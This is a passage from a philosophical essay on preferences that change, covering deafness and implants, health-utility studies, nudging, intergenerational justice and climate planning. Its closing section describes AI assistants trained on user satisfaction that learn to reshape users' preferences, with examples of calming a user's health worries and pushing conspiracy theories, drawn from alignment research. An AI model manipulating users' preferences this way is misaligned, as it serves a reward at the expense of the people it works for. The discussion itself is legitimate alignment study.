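The philosopher Philip Pettit worried that Harman had refuted the principle only for preferences that arise from love. Harman replies that once we know the general principle is false, we have no reason to believe it about other cases. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why people are glad in those other cases. Her own example is a person who likes being lazy and challenging authority. If she joined the army reserves in peacetime, she would become tough and respectful, and would value being so. The town's case is more like this one than the girl's. Most city-dwellers would be glad of the city because their tastes had changed, and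 few would love it as a mother loves her son.

### Two possible Stevies

Harman thinks Stevie's parents should choose the implant, because deafness limits a person's life in important ways and deaf culture doesn't make up for what is lost. She admits this is controversial, but her objection to arguing from later gladness doesn't depend on it. She also doesn't think parents should remove every trait that makes a child's life harder. A child's race or sexual orientation may be a burden in a racist or homophobic society, but she denies that parents should change it if they could. She suggests that those burdens come almost entirely from other people's prejudice, while most of the burdens of deafness don't.

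Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, doesn't share Harman's view that deafness is worse. Closing off some possibilities opens others, and many deaf people would deny that the possibilities open to them are inferior. The choice also isn't simply between hearing and deafness, because an implant doesn't give a child ordinary hearing. Doctors usually judge an implant's success by how well the child speaks, but some deaf advocates think they should ask whether the child has good access to any language, including sign language.

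The parents can't easily leave the decision to Stevie, because doctors generally think implants work best if a child receives one before the age of three. Nine out of ten deaf children have hearing parents, who may find it hard to imagine either of the adults their child could become. But they can learn what their child would come to value by asking people like those adults, even if they can't imagine valuing it themselves. Howard thinks this is one of the attractions of telling a child "you'll be glad I did it".

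But Stevie may be equally glad with or without an implant, and he could be reasonable and well informed in either case. If he stayed deaf, he could value signing and his place in a deaf community. Howard therefore thinks that predicted gladness never justifies a choice by itself, even when the choice wouldn't affect anyone's character. For example, if Harman's alternative to working on her paper had been an evening with an old friend, she would have been glad of either choice.

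Howard proposes that it is permissible to do something for someone if he would reasonably be glad that we did it and would reasonably have regretted it if we hadn't. A child who will be glad of her piano lessons, and who would have been sorry to miss them, meets this condition. Stevie doesn't, because he would regret neither choice. His parents may still choose wrongly. Some deaf advocates grant that a child with an implant may grow up to endorse it, but still believe that it was a disservice to him.

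More testimony from contented adults on either side won't settle the disagreement, but it would help to know how often implants fail and whether children who receive them can still learn to sign and take part in deaf communities. If most of them could do both, they would lose less of what deaf people value. Any disagreement that remained would be about what makes a life go well.

### What patients' judgements show

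Health researchers have found that patients usually rate life with their condition more highly than other people do. One common way to measure these ratings is the time trade-off, in which researchers ask people how many years of life they would give up to be healthy for the rest. If someone thinks ten years with an illness are worth the same as eight healthy ones, the illness has a utility of 0.8 for her.

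In *Misremembering colostomies*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) tested whether experience removes the difference between how patients and the public rate life with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. They surveyed 195 colostomy patients by mail, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and recruited 567 members of the public online. The former patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower utility than the current patients did. Their ratings were close to the public's, although most of the public had presumably never had a colostomy.

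*Systematic review of health state utility values*, which covers colorectal cancer, reports a utility gap of 0.20 between former patients whose colostomies had been reversed and people who still had one. Over ten years, that gap is equivalent to two years in full health.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients may have relied on a theory about what a colostomy must have done to them instead of remembering their lives accurately. If so, their ratings contain a mistake about the past. But the two groups were different people who may have differed in other ways. Asking the same people before and after a change would be better. Barnato, Smith and colleagues planned to do this in a trial of biofeedback for urge incontinence, by comparing women's ratings before treatment with their ratings in hindsight.

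The gap between patients and the public varies. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* compares about 200 people who had this bowel disease with 221 members of the public.

| State | Patients | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mild disease with fistulas | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Severe disease | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Severe disease with fistulas | 0.69 | 0.59 |

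Only the severe states produced a significant difference. For pain, the difference went the other way. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found that patients in pain rated being in pain lower than other people did. They had predicted this, since pain often has no outward sign and healthy people may underestimate it. So people don't always come to think well of what happens to them.

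The usual gap may arise because healthy people picture the shock of becoming ill and forget that they would adapt, as *Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2005) points out. That would be a factual mistake, which the public should correct. But perhaps neither side is mistaken. *It Must be Awful for Them* (2006) suggests that people may judge a condition by its distance from their own, so an illness looks like a great loss to someone healthy but not to someone who already has it. It also found that people distinguished less between mild and severe lung disease when they read about only one of them, so some of the differences in such studies may come from how the questionnaire is designed.

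These studies can show that people predict their feelings badly. If today's residents expected to be miserable in the city and experience showed they wouldn't be, they should revise their rating of 2. But people's answers to a time trade-off also depend on how much they value a life, which isn't a prediction. A current patient who would give up no years to be rid of her colostomy and a former patient who would give up two might agree about what the current patient's days are like, but value that life differently.

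The former patients are also a problem for Mill's proposal to ask people who know both kinds of life, because their ratings match those of people who know only one. If others had gone from health to a colostomy, their ratings would probably have changed too. This is a reason to doubt that having lived both lives makes someone an impartial judge, but it doesn't show whether to trust the ratings people gave before their health changed or after.

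### Sour grapes and character planning

The most common reason for distrusting contented people is that they may have learned to want only what they can get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the fox the model for adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if a lack of options had shaped those wants.

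Elster didn't object to all adjustment. The Stoics advised people to train themselves to want what they could have, and Elster called this deliberate effort character planning. A woman who can't have children might decide to put more of herself into teaching, and come to love it. She knows what she is doing and why, whereas the fox changes without noticing. The fox's kind of change usually lowers a person's opinion of what they can't have. Character planning tends to raise their opinion of what they can have, so the teacher can still think that having children is wonderful.

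The distinction is clear in these cases, but most people fall between them. The town's residents love the forest because they grew up beside it, not because they decided to love it or were consoling themselves for the lack of a city. If we reject every preference that people formed without planning to, we will have to reject most of what anyone wants.

Donald Bruckner gave the best-known defence of such preferences in a 2009 article, "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences". He argued that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that we can tell the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal. For example, a man in a small town with no opera may have joined the brass band because nothing else was on offer. If he thinks about how this happened and is still happy to be a bandsman, he has good reason to go to practice. The fox's preference fails this test, because he would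 be embarrassed to learn that he stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them.

Another check is to offer the fox some grapes. If he eats them, his indifference depended on their being out of reach. This test is sensible for one person whose options can change, but it works less well for comparing two lives. The colostomy patients stopped giving high ratings after their operations were reversed, which looks like sour grapes. But the public might also stop giving low ratings if they had colostomies. In the grid, too, each group thinks little of the place it didn't get. So if changing with circumstances discredits a preference, it may discredit the preferences on both sides.

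### The clown and the deaf adult

Howard uses Elster's idea to explain a case in which a person's later gladness clearly doesn't justify what was done to him. The journalist A. J. Liebling described an old clown from the Fratellini family who, on French television, blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown added that some people would now disapprove of that sort of thing.

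The clown's father could have predicted that his son would be grateful. But he was closing off nearly every other life for the boy, so he couldn't know whether the gratitude would come from a love of clowning or only from the need to make the best of things. If he had left the boy alone, his son would probably have been glad of that too, and the father would have had no such reason to doubt the gladness. Howard concludes that the son's gladness could justify the father's choice only in the second case.

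She thinks Stevie's mother is in a different position. The mother can reasonably believe that a deaf child who learns sign language has as many worthwhile lives open to him as a child with an implant, and that many of the obstacles he will meet come from how other people treat deafness. If so, she needn't dismiss Stevie's future gladness as a way of coping.

One might object that the clown's father broke a child's legs, so we can condemn him without knowing whether the clown's gladness is adaptive. Howard replies that the example would work as well if a surgeon had altered the boy's walk, and that seems right. A harder problem is that every serious upbringing closes off some lives. A girl who practises the violin for five hours a day from the age of four will have fewer careers open to her at twenty, and most people would judge her parents by how much they closed off and what she got in return.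 Judging them this way requires a view about what is worth having, which Howard was trying to avoid.

Elizabeth Barnes objects to treating disabled people's satisfaction as adaptive in "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009). Many disabled people say they value their lives as they are. A critic who dismisses this testimony because they have adapted to something bad assumes that disability is bad, which the testimony gives us reason to doubt. Her objection is strongest against the account Howard attributes to Martha Nussbaum, on which a preference is adaptive only if people have come to prefer a worse option. On that account, we would have to know that deafness was worse before we could set aside what deaf people say about it.

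Harman agrees with Barnes that a deaf woman who is glad to be deaf needn't be making any mistake. But she denies that this shows deafness is as good as hearing, since people can reasonably be glad of traits that shaped them whether or not the traits made their lives better. So although Barnes has shown that critics can't simply dismiss such testimony, accepting it doesn't settle whether deafness is as good as hearing.

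Better evidence would come from people who still have a choice. If a deaf adult could easily have an implant and turns it down, she isn't rejecting it because it's out of reach. But because implants work less well in adults, her refusal wouldn't tell us much about what to choose for a baby.

### Does a bad cause discredit a preference?

Suppose someone burns down the town's forest so that the council has to build the city. Fifty years later the inhabitants love their streets, and they still do after learning about the arson and thinking it over. It would be absurd to demolish the city because their love of it resulted from a crime, or to conclude from that love that the arsonist did nothing wrong.

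Similarly, the clown's love of clowning is a good reason for a circus to hire him, but it doesn't excuse his father for causing it. A preference can count fully when we decide how to treat the person who now has it, yet be irrelevant to whether anyone should have caused it. Much of the disagreement about adaptive preferences comes from treating these two questions as one.

If people would come to love whatever the council built, their loving it is no evidence that the council chose well. But their love for it still matters a great deal to how well they live, which is why the diagonal view counts it.

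A bad cause can discredit a preference for the person who has it if it works through a false belief. A girl whose teachers convinced her that she was stupid may not want to go to university, and may endorse that preference when she thinks about it, because she expects to fail. Once she learns that she is clever, she may change her mind. If she doesn't, she has a complaint against her teachers, but it is hard to see why anyone should overrule her.

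The children in *Brave New World* who are conditioned to dislike books are a harder case, because they may have no false beliefs left when they grow up. Yet people who gradually came to the same dislike without any conditioning would miss just as much. The state wronged the children by conditioning them, but that doesn't make a life without books any worse.

John Rawls thought later acceptance wasn't enough to justify paternalism. He imagined a psychiatrist deciding whether to give a patient a treatment, such as electric shocks, that would make her abandon a philosophical belief and later endorse both her new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist could defend the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but she will be glad only because he treated her.

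Howard thinks Rawls dismisses the patient's approval too quickly. Approval that the treatment simply implanted does nothing to justify it, but the patient may since have developed values of her own and be able to defend the treatment by appealing to them. Education also changes children's values without their consent, and we don't usually discount an adult's gratitude to a good teacher. On this account, the patient's approval counts only if she could have come to disapprove. It has some weight if she met good objections and was free to act on them, but none if the treatment would have made her approve whatever she learned.

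### Approval that comes with the change

Governments face this difficulty when they nudge people. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when a library café lists its healthier dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, proposed that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". This is the judgement a person would make after the nudge if she had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and no irrational habits of thought. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, adds that we should ask whether she is glad she was nudged, as well as whether she is glad of her choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

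The test seems reasonable for lunch, since the diner wanted to be healthy all along. But Sunstein himself, writing with L. A. Paul in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), argues that it gives no unique answer when the choice changes what people value, because they may be happy with their choices either way. Paul and Sunstein think that looking at people's welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious questions about incommensurability.

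In Pettigrew's example, a government nudges a man to adopt a child when he would rather not. Once he has the child, he will love it and be glad he was nudged. So the nudge passes the test of later approval, even though the government pushed him towards something he didn't want and relied on his coming to want it.

Requiring approval both before and after would protect the reluctant father, but it would still allow another bad nudge. Pettigrew describes a man who values being a parent slightly more than being childless. If he adopts, he will still prefer being a parent, but he will value both lives much less.

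| Standpoint | Childless life | Parent's life |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent would approve of the nudge at both times, yet he would exchange a life he rated at 120 for one he rated at 12. The case is also a counterexample to Howard's rule. He would be glad if he adopted, and if he didn't, he would keep his old values and slightly regret not adopting. Yet he seems to have good reason to stay childless.

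Pettigrew's solution is to ask for approval at both times, but to use a weighted average of the person's selves instead of his attitudes at each time. Suppose each man gives his present self three times the weight of his future self. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for not adopting, so the nudge is illegitimate. For the happy parent, adopting scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, which is more than the 12 for not adopting. Afterwards, he will also prefer having adopted, so the nudge is legitimate.

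This result is awkward because the case of the happy parent was the original objection to Thaler and Sunstein's test. Pettigrew can say that the man was never as opposed to adopting as he seemed, since he should have been giving weight to his future self. But with these numbers, the nudge fails only if he gives his present self more than about 97% of the weight. If a process produces enough enthusiasm, that enthusiasm can therefore outweigh almost any reluctance. If the man gave his present self 95% of the weight, a government would only have to make him rate parenthood above 88.

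The test is harder to pass in the town. Suppose a resident who would live through the building work gives her present self three-quarters of the weight. The city then scores 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 10 = 4 and the forest scores 8, so a campaign to nudge her into supporting the city would be illegitimate. With the same weights, the campaign could become legitimate if living in the city would make her rate it above 26.

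Many people have never decided how much weight to give their future selves. Pettigrew thinks a government may sometimes nudge them if it has strong evidence of the weights they would choose. He opposes letting it choose the weights itself, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He objects to a body with so much power over people's lives choosing what they care about. He doesn't object simply to others helping to form a person's aims, since that happens to everybody.

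Defining autonomy as endorsing one's preferences on reflection doesn't explain what is wrong with manipulating someone into having preferences they later endorse. In Pettigrew's (2021) *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child. When he later finds out, he is grateful, because he loves his child more than anything else in his life. On reflection, he endorses both his new preferences and the way he came to have them. Most people would still say the government violated his autonomy.

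If the endorsement has to come before the change, nobody who had been reluctant to have children could be an autonomous parent, however freely he had changed his mind. If endorsement at the time is enough, some addicts will count as autonomous. Pettigrew also asks whether the whole person or each successive self should be autonomous, since a rule that one self adopts may restrict another. He leaves these questions open.

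We can avoid part of the difficulty by asking people about the method separately from the result. A man who doesn't want children can still say in advance which ways of changing his mind he would accept. He might accept arguments from friends or an invitation to spend a weekend with their children, but not subliminal messages. He answers with the preferences he has now, so the process can't have produced his answer. This wouldn't help with babies or people who don't exist yet, but the council could ask today's residents how it may try to win them over.

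## Shaping what the next generation will want

A newborn in the town does not yet love forests or cities, so the council has no preference of hers to respect or override. Arneson and Faith could refuse their pills because of what they already cared about, but the child would lose nothing she already cared about, whatever her elders taught her to want.

She will want food, warmth and company however her parents raise her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes an approach that starts from basic needs, things whose lack severely harms anyone, whatever their nationality, status or religion. A generation that accepts this approach knows what it must not take from its successors, but it still doesn't know whether to teach them to love trees or trams.

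A generation can't avoid teaching its successors something. Zwarthoed (2015), in *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice*, points out that a generation shapes its successors' wants both by what it leaves them and by how it educates them, where education includes school, television and a neighbour's telling-off. This influence is hard to measure against what children would want if nobody interfered. Adults who stopped influencing children altogether would have to stop educating them. If "not interfering" instead means carrying on as usual, the baseline is arbitrary, because children in other times and places have grown up wanting much less.

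### Teaching children to want little

Cheap preferences are preferences that take few resources to satisfy. Someone who is content with lentils has cheap preferences even if she is rich, but someone who eats lentils because she can't afford the meat she longs for does not.

Zwarthoed asks what would follow if subjective well-being were all that mattered. She doesn't think it is, but she considers the case because any theory that gives weight to people's own view of their lives will face some of the same difficulties. She begins with the principle that each generation should leave the next at least as good a prospect of well-being as it received. She takes well-being to be the satisfaction of a person's preferences about her own life, provided those preferences would survive a reasonable amount of informed and careful thought.

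Resources are scarce, and people may not be able to keep satisfying tastes like ours. Zwarthoed cites a 2014 World Wildlife Fund estimate that humanity was using the ecological services of one and a half Earths. If everyone lived like the average resident of Denmark or Belgium, we would need almost four. A generation could respond by consuming less or by inventing more efficient machines. It could also leave its successors fewer resources and teach them to be satisfied with less.

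If only satisfaction counts, the last method is as good as the others, so a generation may teach its children preferences that take few resources to satisfy. It must do so if their prospects would otherwise be worse than its own. It then seems free to use up whatever the children have learned not to want.

One objection is that expensive tastes make people work harder and invent more, so children who want a lot may end up with more to share. Zwarthoed replies that it would be risky to count on resources growing forever. This is reasonable, but there is also a risk that a generation content with little may neglect the research it would need to deal with a drought or an epidemic.

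### Cheap compared with what?

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen discusses the same argument in *"Equality of what?" and intergenerational justice* (2012). According to Zwarthoed, he calls one generation's preferences more expensive than another's if the first generation would get less satisfaction from the same goods. Zwarthoed instead compares a generation's preferences with others that the same generation could have learned.

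The two measures can give different results. Suppose a tall generation could learn to be content with anything from five to ten pieces of bread a day, and a short generation with anything from one to seven. If the short generation grows up wanting four, its preferences are cheap by Lippert-Rasmussen's measure, because the tall generation could never be content with so little. They are expensive by Zwarthoed's, because the short generation could have learned to be content with one. Lippert-Rasmussen's measure suits the question of whether one generation owes another compensation for its expensive preferences, but an educator needs Zwarthoed's.

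### Are cheap preferences worthless?

Zwarthoed considers three objections to teaching cheap preferences. The first, the Objective Good Objection, is that people could learn to be satisfied with worthless things, such as a ruined landscape. She concedes that a purely subjective theory can't fully answer this, but she thinks critics are too quick to assume that cheap things are worthless. Watching a sunset costs almost nothing, and many theories count it as a good way to spend an evening. Her requirement of careful thought also rules out some bad cases. An informed person wouldn't normally prefer a diet that was cheap because it was inadequate, since she could foresee the harm to her health.

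This requirement excludes harmful preferences better than it excludes empty ones. A healthy, well-informed adult could still love the plastic trees that Krieger was willing to plant.

Bykvist addressed the problem in a 2009 chapter, which Gosseries and Meyer summarise in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*. He keeps the diagonal view but, like an endorsement theorist, adds that what people favour must merit concern. On this view, a school could improve its pupils' lives by teaching them to love sunsets, but probably not by teaching them to love car parks.

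Bykvist's amendment doesn't help with the problem Lippert-Rasmussen raises. Sunsets merit concern and enjoying them uses no oil, so a generation could burn all the oil and teach its children to love sunsets. The children would still have good lives by Bykvist's amended standard.

### Parents who spend their children's savings

Zwarthoed calls this the Fairness Objection. She compares such parents to the Thénardiers, the innkeepers in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who raise children in hardship while making life easy for themselves. One could answer the objection by requiring each generation to leave a fair share of resources, whatever anyone wants, but she hopes to answer it without giving up the view that justice between generations is about well-being.

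Zwarthoed's first answer is that children copy their parents, so parents who want frugal children will have to become frugal too. She quotes the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who wears a watch his children would never wear and clothes his sons have outgrown. Parents who come to want less no longer need to use up so much. Zwarthoed admits that this answer is incomplete. Nobody knows how closely children follow such examples. Adults who don't bring up or teach children could go on consuming as before, and parents could return to their old habits once their children had left home.

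Her better answer depends on how the children learn their cheap preferences, which is also the subject of the third objection.

### Autonomy before and after

The Autonomy Objection is that adults who set out to give children particular wants prevent them from deciding for themselves how to live. Adults can train themselves to want less, as the Stoics did, and remain autonomous because they choose to, but a child acquires most of her habits before she can choose them.

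Zwarthoed replies with the philosopher Matthew Clayton's distinction between autonomy as a precondition and autonomy as an end-state. If autonomy is a precondition, educators must not instil any values or preferences before a child can assess them. If it is an end-state, they may instil some, provided they also teach her to think critically and she can later reject what they taught. On the second view, parents may raise a girl to prefer bicycles to cars if she will be able to consider at twenty whether she agrees with them.

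Clayton thinks parents should treat autonomy as a precondition in religion and other comprehensive views of how to live. Zwarthoed argues that they can't do this with consumption, because they have to feed and clothe their children in some way. Even attempting it would require at least a ban on advertising, since research suggests that children under eight mistake advertisements for entertainment or information. She thinks parents in a consumer society can only choose between encouraging cheap preferences and letting expensive ones develop.

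This seems right about habits, but it proves less about deliberate teaching. Parents have to choose whether to feed a child meat, but they don't have to tell her that meat-eaters are wicked. Religion is similar to food in that children pick up habits from their parents whether or not the parents pray before meals. If unavoidable influence makes Clayton's stricter standard impossible to meet for food, it makes the standard at least harder to meet for religion.

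Someone who cares only about satisfaction may also wonder why children should learn to question their preferences, since conditioning would be more reliable. Children taught to think critically might reject their easily satisfied preferences and end up frustrated, while conditioned children would probably keep them.

Zwarthoed gives two reasons why the ability to revise one's preferences helps people live well by their own standards. The first comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that autonomy suits societies where technology, work and moral opinion change quickly. For example, a miner's son who can only want to be a miner will struggle to live well by his own standards if the mine closes. The second is that a person's upbringing may not suit her character, and if she can't revise the preferences it gave her, she will never feel that her life is her own.

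A conditioner could reply that he would instil the feeling of ownership as well. Zwarthoed answers that the child may later need to change his tastes. Suppose a school conditions a boy to love a vegan diet and feel ashamed of wanting meat, and his body later stops using plant protein efficiently. He will stick to a diet that harms him, whereas a boy who had learned to question his tastes could change. Children also pick up beliefs about sex, religion and success from churches, companies and relatives, and some of these will be bad for them. They need to be able to challenge those beliefs, and people who can do that can usually challenge their conditioned tastes as well.

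The last point is persuasive as long as critical thinking spreads from one subject to another, but it may not always do so. A school could teach pupils to be sceptical of priests and salesmen while never letting them doubt the value of thrift.

### How much must the town save?

If children can revise their preferences, some may come to want more than they learned to want. Zwarthoed concludes that their parents must leave enough to make such a change worthwhile. It would be pointless for a woman to decide at thirty that she would rather have a garden if the previous generation had built on all the land. So parents can't use up everything their children have learned to do without. This is Zwarthoed's main answer to the Fairness Objection.

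The strength of this answer depends on how many children will change their minds. Suppose the present generation has 1,000 units of resources and the next generation will have 100 members. Someone with cheap preferences needs 4 units to live as well as someone with expensive preferences does on 10. If the present generation conditions its children to have cheap preferences, it can leave them 400 units and use 600. If it teaches them to think for themselves and expects five to develop expensive preferences, it should leave 95 × 4 + 5 × 10 = 430 units and can use 570, which is only 5% less.

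If half of the children were going to change their minds, the parents would have to leave 700 units. But Zwarthoed expects many children to keep living frugally, so she accepts that their parents may deplete resources somewhat.

Following Raz, she decides what to save by asking whether the next generation will have an adequate range of options, not by counting the people likely to change their minds. Adequacy depends more on variety than on number. Someone choosing among a hundred nearly identical houses has less of a choice than someone choosing between a city flat and a country cottage. For Raz, options are varied enough if they let a person use all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use, or decline to develop any of them.

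On this test, what a generation must leave depends partly on whether the thing can be provided in small amounts. Parents can leave a little fuel for the one child in a hundred who will want to drive, but they can't leave a hundredth of an old forest for the one who will want to walk in it. So even an unlikely change of mind could require the town to keep a large wood, unless the child could reach one elsewhere by train.

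Under Raz's test, the residents also can't reduce what they owe by felling the trees, because the test starts from the capacities children are born with. A child who has never been in a forest is less likely to want one. If the residents saved only for the changes of mind they expected, they could fell the trees, leave hardly anyone who would miss them, and owe less as a result.

But then Zwarthoed is no longer relying only on satisfaction, because an option that nobody takes up satisfies nobody. She could reply that justice concerns people's prospects, not how their lives turn out. She measures prospects by adding up how satisfied a typical person would be in each of the lives open to that person. By that measure, forty dull lives worth 1 each are as good as two splendid ones worth 20 each, but Raz's point was that a long list of similar options isn't worth much. If revision is unlikely,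 the requirement to save depends mostly on the value of having real alternatives, whether or not people use them. That value is a good reason to save, but a theory that counts only satisfied preferences can't easily explain why.

### Two ways to travel without oil

The same difficulty arises when a government builds roads and railways. In *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) imagine a planner laying out a new urban district that must eventually produce no carbon emissions. She could design it for electric cars, or for walking, cycling and public transport. Both systems would run on renewable energy, but they would differ in privacy, comfort, health and how much neighbours see of one another.

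Economists usually compare such plans by cost, including the value of what people give up. They measure that value by what people would pay, which depends on their tastes. Suppose a woman would want £3,000 a year to give up her car if she had grown up in the car district, but only £500 if she had grown up among trams. The cost to her of living without a car then depends on which district the planner builds, so the planner can't use either figure as a neutral price when choosing between the districts.

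Mattauch and Hepburn think climate models therefore get costs wrong. If a policy leads people to like low-carbon goods more, they lose less by giving up the alternatives, so a model that holds tastes fixed will overestimate the cost of cutting emissions. This could also affect the choice between a carbon tax and a cap on emissions with tradable permits. If paying for carbon made people care more about the climate, a tax would cut emissions further than expected, while under a cap emissions would stay at the cap and permits would get cheaper. Mattauch and Hepburn doubt that this effect is large, and expect buildings and streets to change people's tastes more than prices do.

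### Do institutions really change tastes?

Their main evidence comes from Rachel Weinberger and Frank Goetzke's research on car ownership in the United States. People who moved from a city with good public transport to one where most people depend on cars tended to own fewer vehicles. They seem to have kept their old habits. This finding is more informative than the fact that people in Manhattan own few cars, which might show only that parking there is expensive.

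The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who dislike driving may have chosen to live near a railway in the first place. Mattauch and Hepburn add that researchers can't yet tell whether the streets change people's tastes or people learn from their neighbours. This may not matter much to a planner, because people can learn from their neighbours to live without a car only if some of those neighbours don't need one.

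Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes reviewed nine experiments suggesting that incentives can change people's preferences, not just their behaviour while the incentives last. Rewards meant to increase contributions to a public good often backfire. What people admire can change too. Thorstein Veblen observed in 1899 that the rich showed off their leisure. Some of their successors now show off by working long hours to pay for expensive things.

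"Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)" (2007), by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, compared East and West Germans, who had lived under different systems for more than forty years. A large household survey asked them in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for people's financial security, for example when they are unemployed, ill or old. East Germans were more likely to choose the state, even after the paper accounted for poorer people having more to gain from state support. The effect was especially strong among older East Germans, who had lived under communism for longer. The two populations were converging, and the paper estimated that the difference would disappear in one to two generations, or about twenty to forty years.

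The age pattern fits the view that the system shaped people's preferences. But millions of people had moved west before East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who stayed may have been more willing to rely on the state from the start. Some answers may also reflect beliefs about whether markets work, which experience can correct, rather than a change in what people want for its own sake. Even so, forty years of different schools, jobs and newspapers very likely made some difference.

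### What should the planner measure?

Since observed preferences can't settle which district to build, Mattauch and Hepburn look for another standard. Planners could ask people which transport tastes they would like to have, but many have never thought about it, and nobody can ask people who aren't born yet.

Planners could also look for fundamental preferences, such as those for comfort, reliability and privacy, and treat a liking for cars or trams as superficial. Mattauch and Hepburn find this approach promising, but it leaves most details of a district undecided. Even fundamental preferences, such as people's willingness to take risks, may change over a century.

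Third, the planner could choose a substantive goal, such as happiness, and ask which district would bring more of it. She would still have to predict how people's tastes would change, but her standard would stay the same. Critics call this paternalistic and point out that very poor people may report being happy because they have adapted to their poverty. Forecasting what will make people happy in 2100 is also hard.

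Mattauch and Hepburn are less hopeful about the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges a policy by what it enables people to do and be. Planners would have to decide how much weight to give each capability. If they used the same weights for everyone, they would in effect be adopting a substantive goal, and if they used each person's own, they would be relying on fundamental preferences again. Mattauch and Hepburn conclude that fundamental preferences and substantive goals are the best guides available, though neither is fully satisfactory.

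Happiness gives the planner a fixed standard, but Zwarthoed's argument applies to it as well. If happiness is the only goal and children can learn to be happy with very little, a government should teach them to do so, and conditioning might work best. A planner who objects to this must value something besides happiness.

### One generation's power over the rest

C. S. Lewis thought that such planning could end in tyranny. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. This includes the power of earlier generations over later ones, which each new generation limits by rebelling against what it inherits. But Lewis thought that if one generation learned to make its descendants into whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be weaker. However good their machines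 were, the generation that shaped them would already have decided how they would use those machines.

Lewis also asked what would guide the people in charge, whom he called the Conditioners. If they regarded every value as something they could produce in others, they would have none left to guide their choice of which to produce. He expected them to follow whatever impulses they had.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same imbalance more soberly. Power shifts among people alive at the same time, but people who will live in the distant future can never gain any over people alive now. We can influence their desires and leave them too few options, and they can't bargain with us or punish us.

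Shaping tastes can also be a more complete form of control than making laws. Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire after a set time, because it was undemocratic to subject people to rules they had never been asked to accept. People who resent an old constitution can campaign to change it, but if their ancestors have successfully shaped their tastes, they may see nothing to object to.

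The usual reply is that nobody can decline this power, since a planner who ignores tastes will still shape them. Mattauch and Hepburn argue that a government that stays out of the matter merely endorses the existing influences and protects no one from them. If the council does nothing about children's tastes, for example, it leaves them to advertisers rather than to the children.

This shows that the living can't avoid influencing the next generation, but it doesn't answer Lewis, who already knew that. He worried about influence so thorough that nobody could rebel against it. East German schools and newspapers shaped people for forty years, yet the effect began to fade within about a decade of reunification. A method that also removed people's ability to change their minds would be much more dangerous, even if it taught better values. This is another reason to prefer Zwarthoed's liberal education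 to conditioning.

Lewis compared good teaching to grown birds teaching young birds to fly, as they do themselves, and conditioning to a poultry-keeper raising young birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. By this distinction, parents who teach thrift are teaching well if they live by it themselves, but are conditioning their children if they teach it so that there will be more oil for themselves.

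## AI systems that influence the preferences they serve

Lewis's Conditioners meant to shape what other people wanted, but a company could do it by accident. Suppose the company trains an AI assistant by rewarding it whenever users are satisfied. The assistant can earn the reward by giving people what they want, or by changing their preferences to match what it already gives them. If the second way is easier, training will favour it.

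Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want them to, have to ask which of a person's preferences a system should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

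So far, this is like a living will. But suppose the assistant has also learned in training that people end up more satisfied if it soothes their health worries than if it keeps encouraging them to eat well. It calms Alice down and supports her new habits. She is truly content, but the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

### A reward function that can change

Researchers usually describe such a system with a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state s and the system takes an action a, which together determine how likely each next state is. A reward function R gives each step a number. The system must find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Researchers who use R to represent what a person wants are assuming that her preferences never change.

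Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a set of them, one for each condition θ that the person's mind could be in. A condition includes her preferences, and also her beliefs and moods as far as they affect how she would rate a step. The system's actions now change the person as well as the world, with probabilities given by

P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Each θ assigns a score to every possible step, including steps that occur while the person has a different θ, so the same step can have several scores. Someone has to decide which θ should score each step, even if θ is treated as part of the state. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

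In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

| Standpoint | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, uninfluenced | 10 | −100 |
| Bob, influenced | −100 | 100 |

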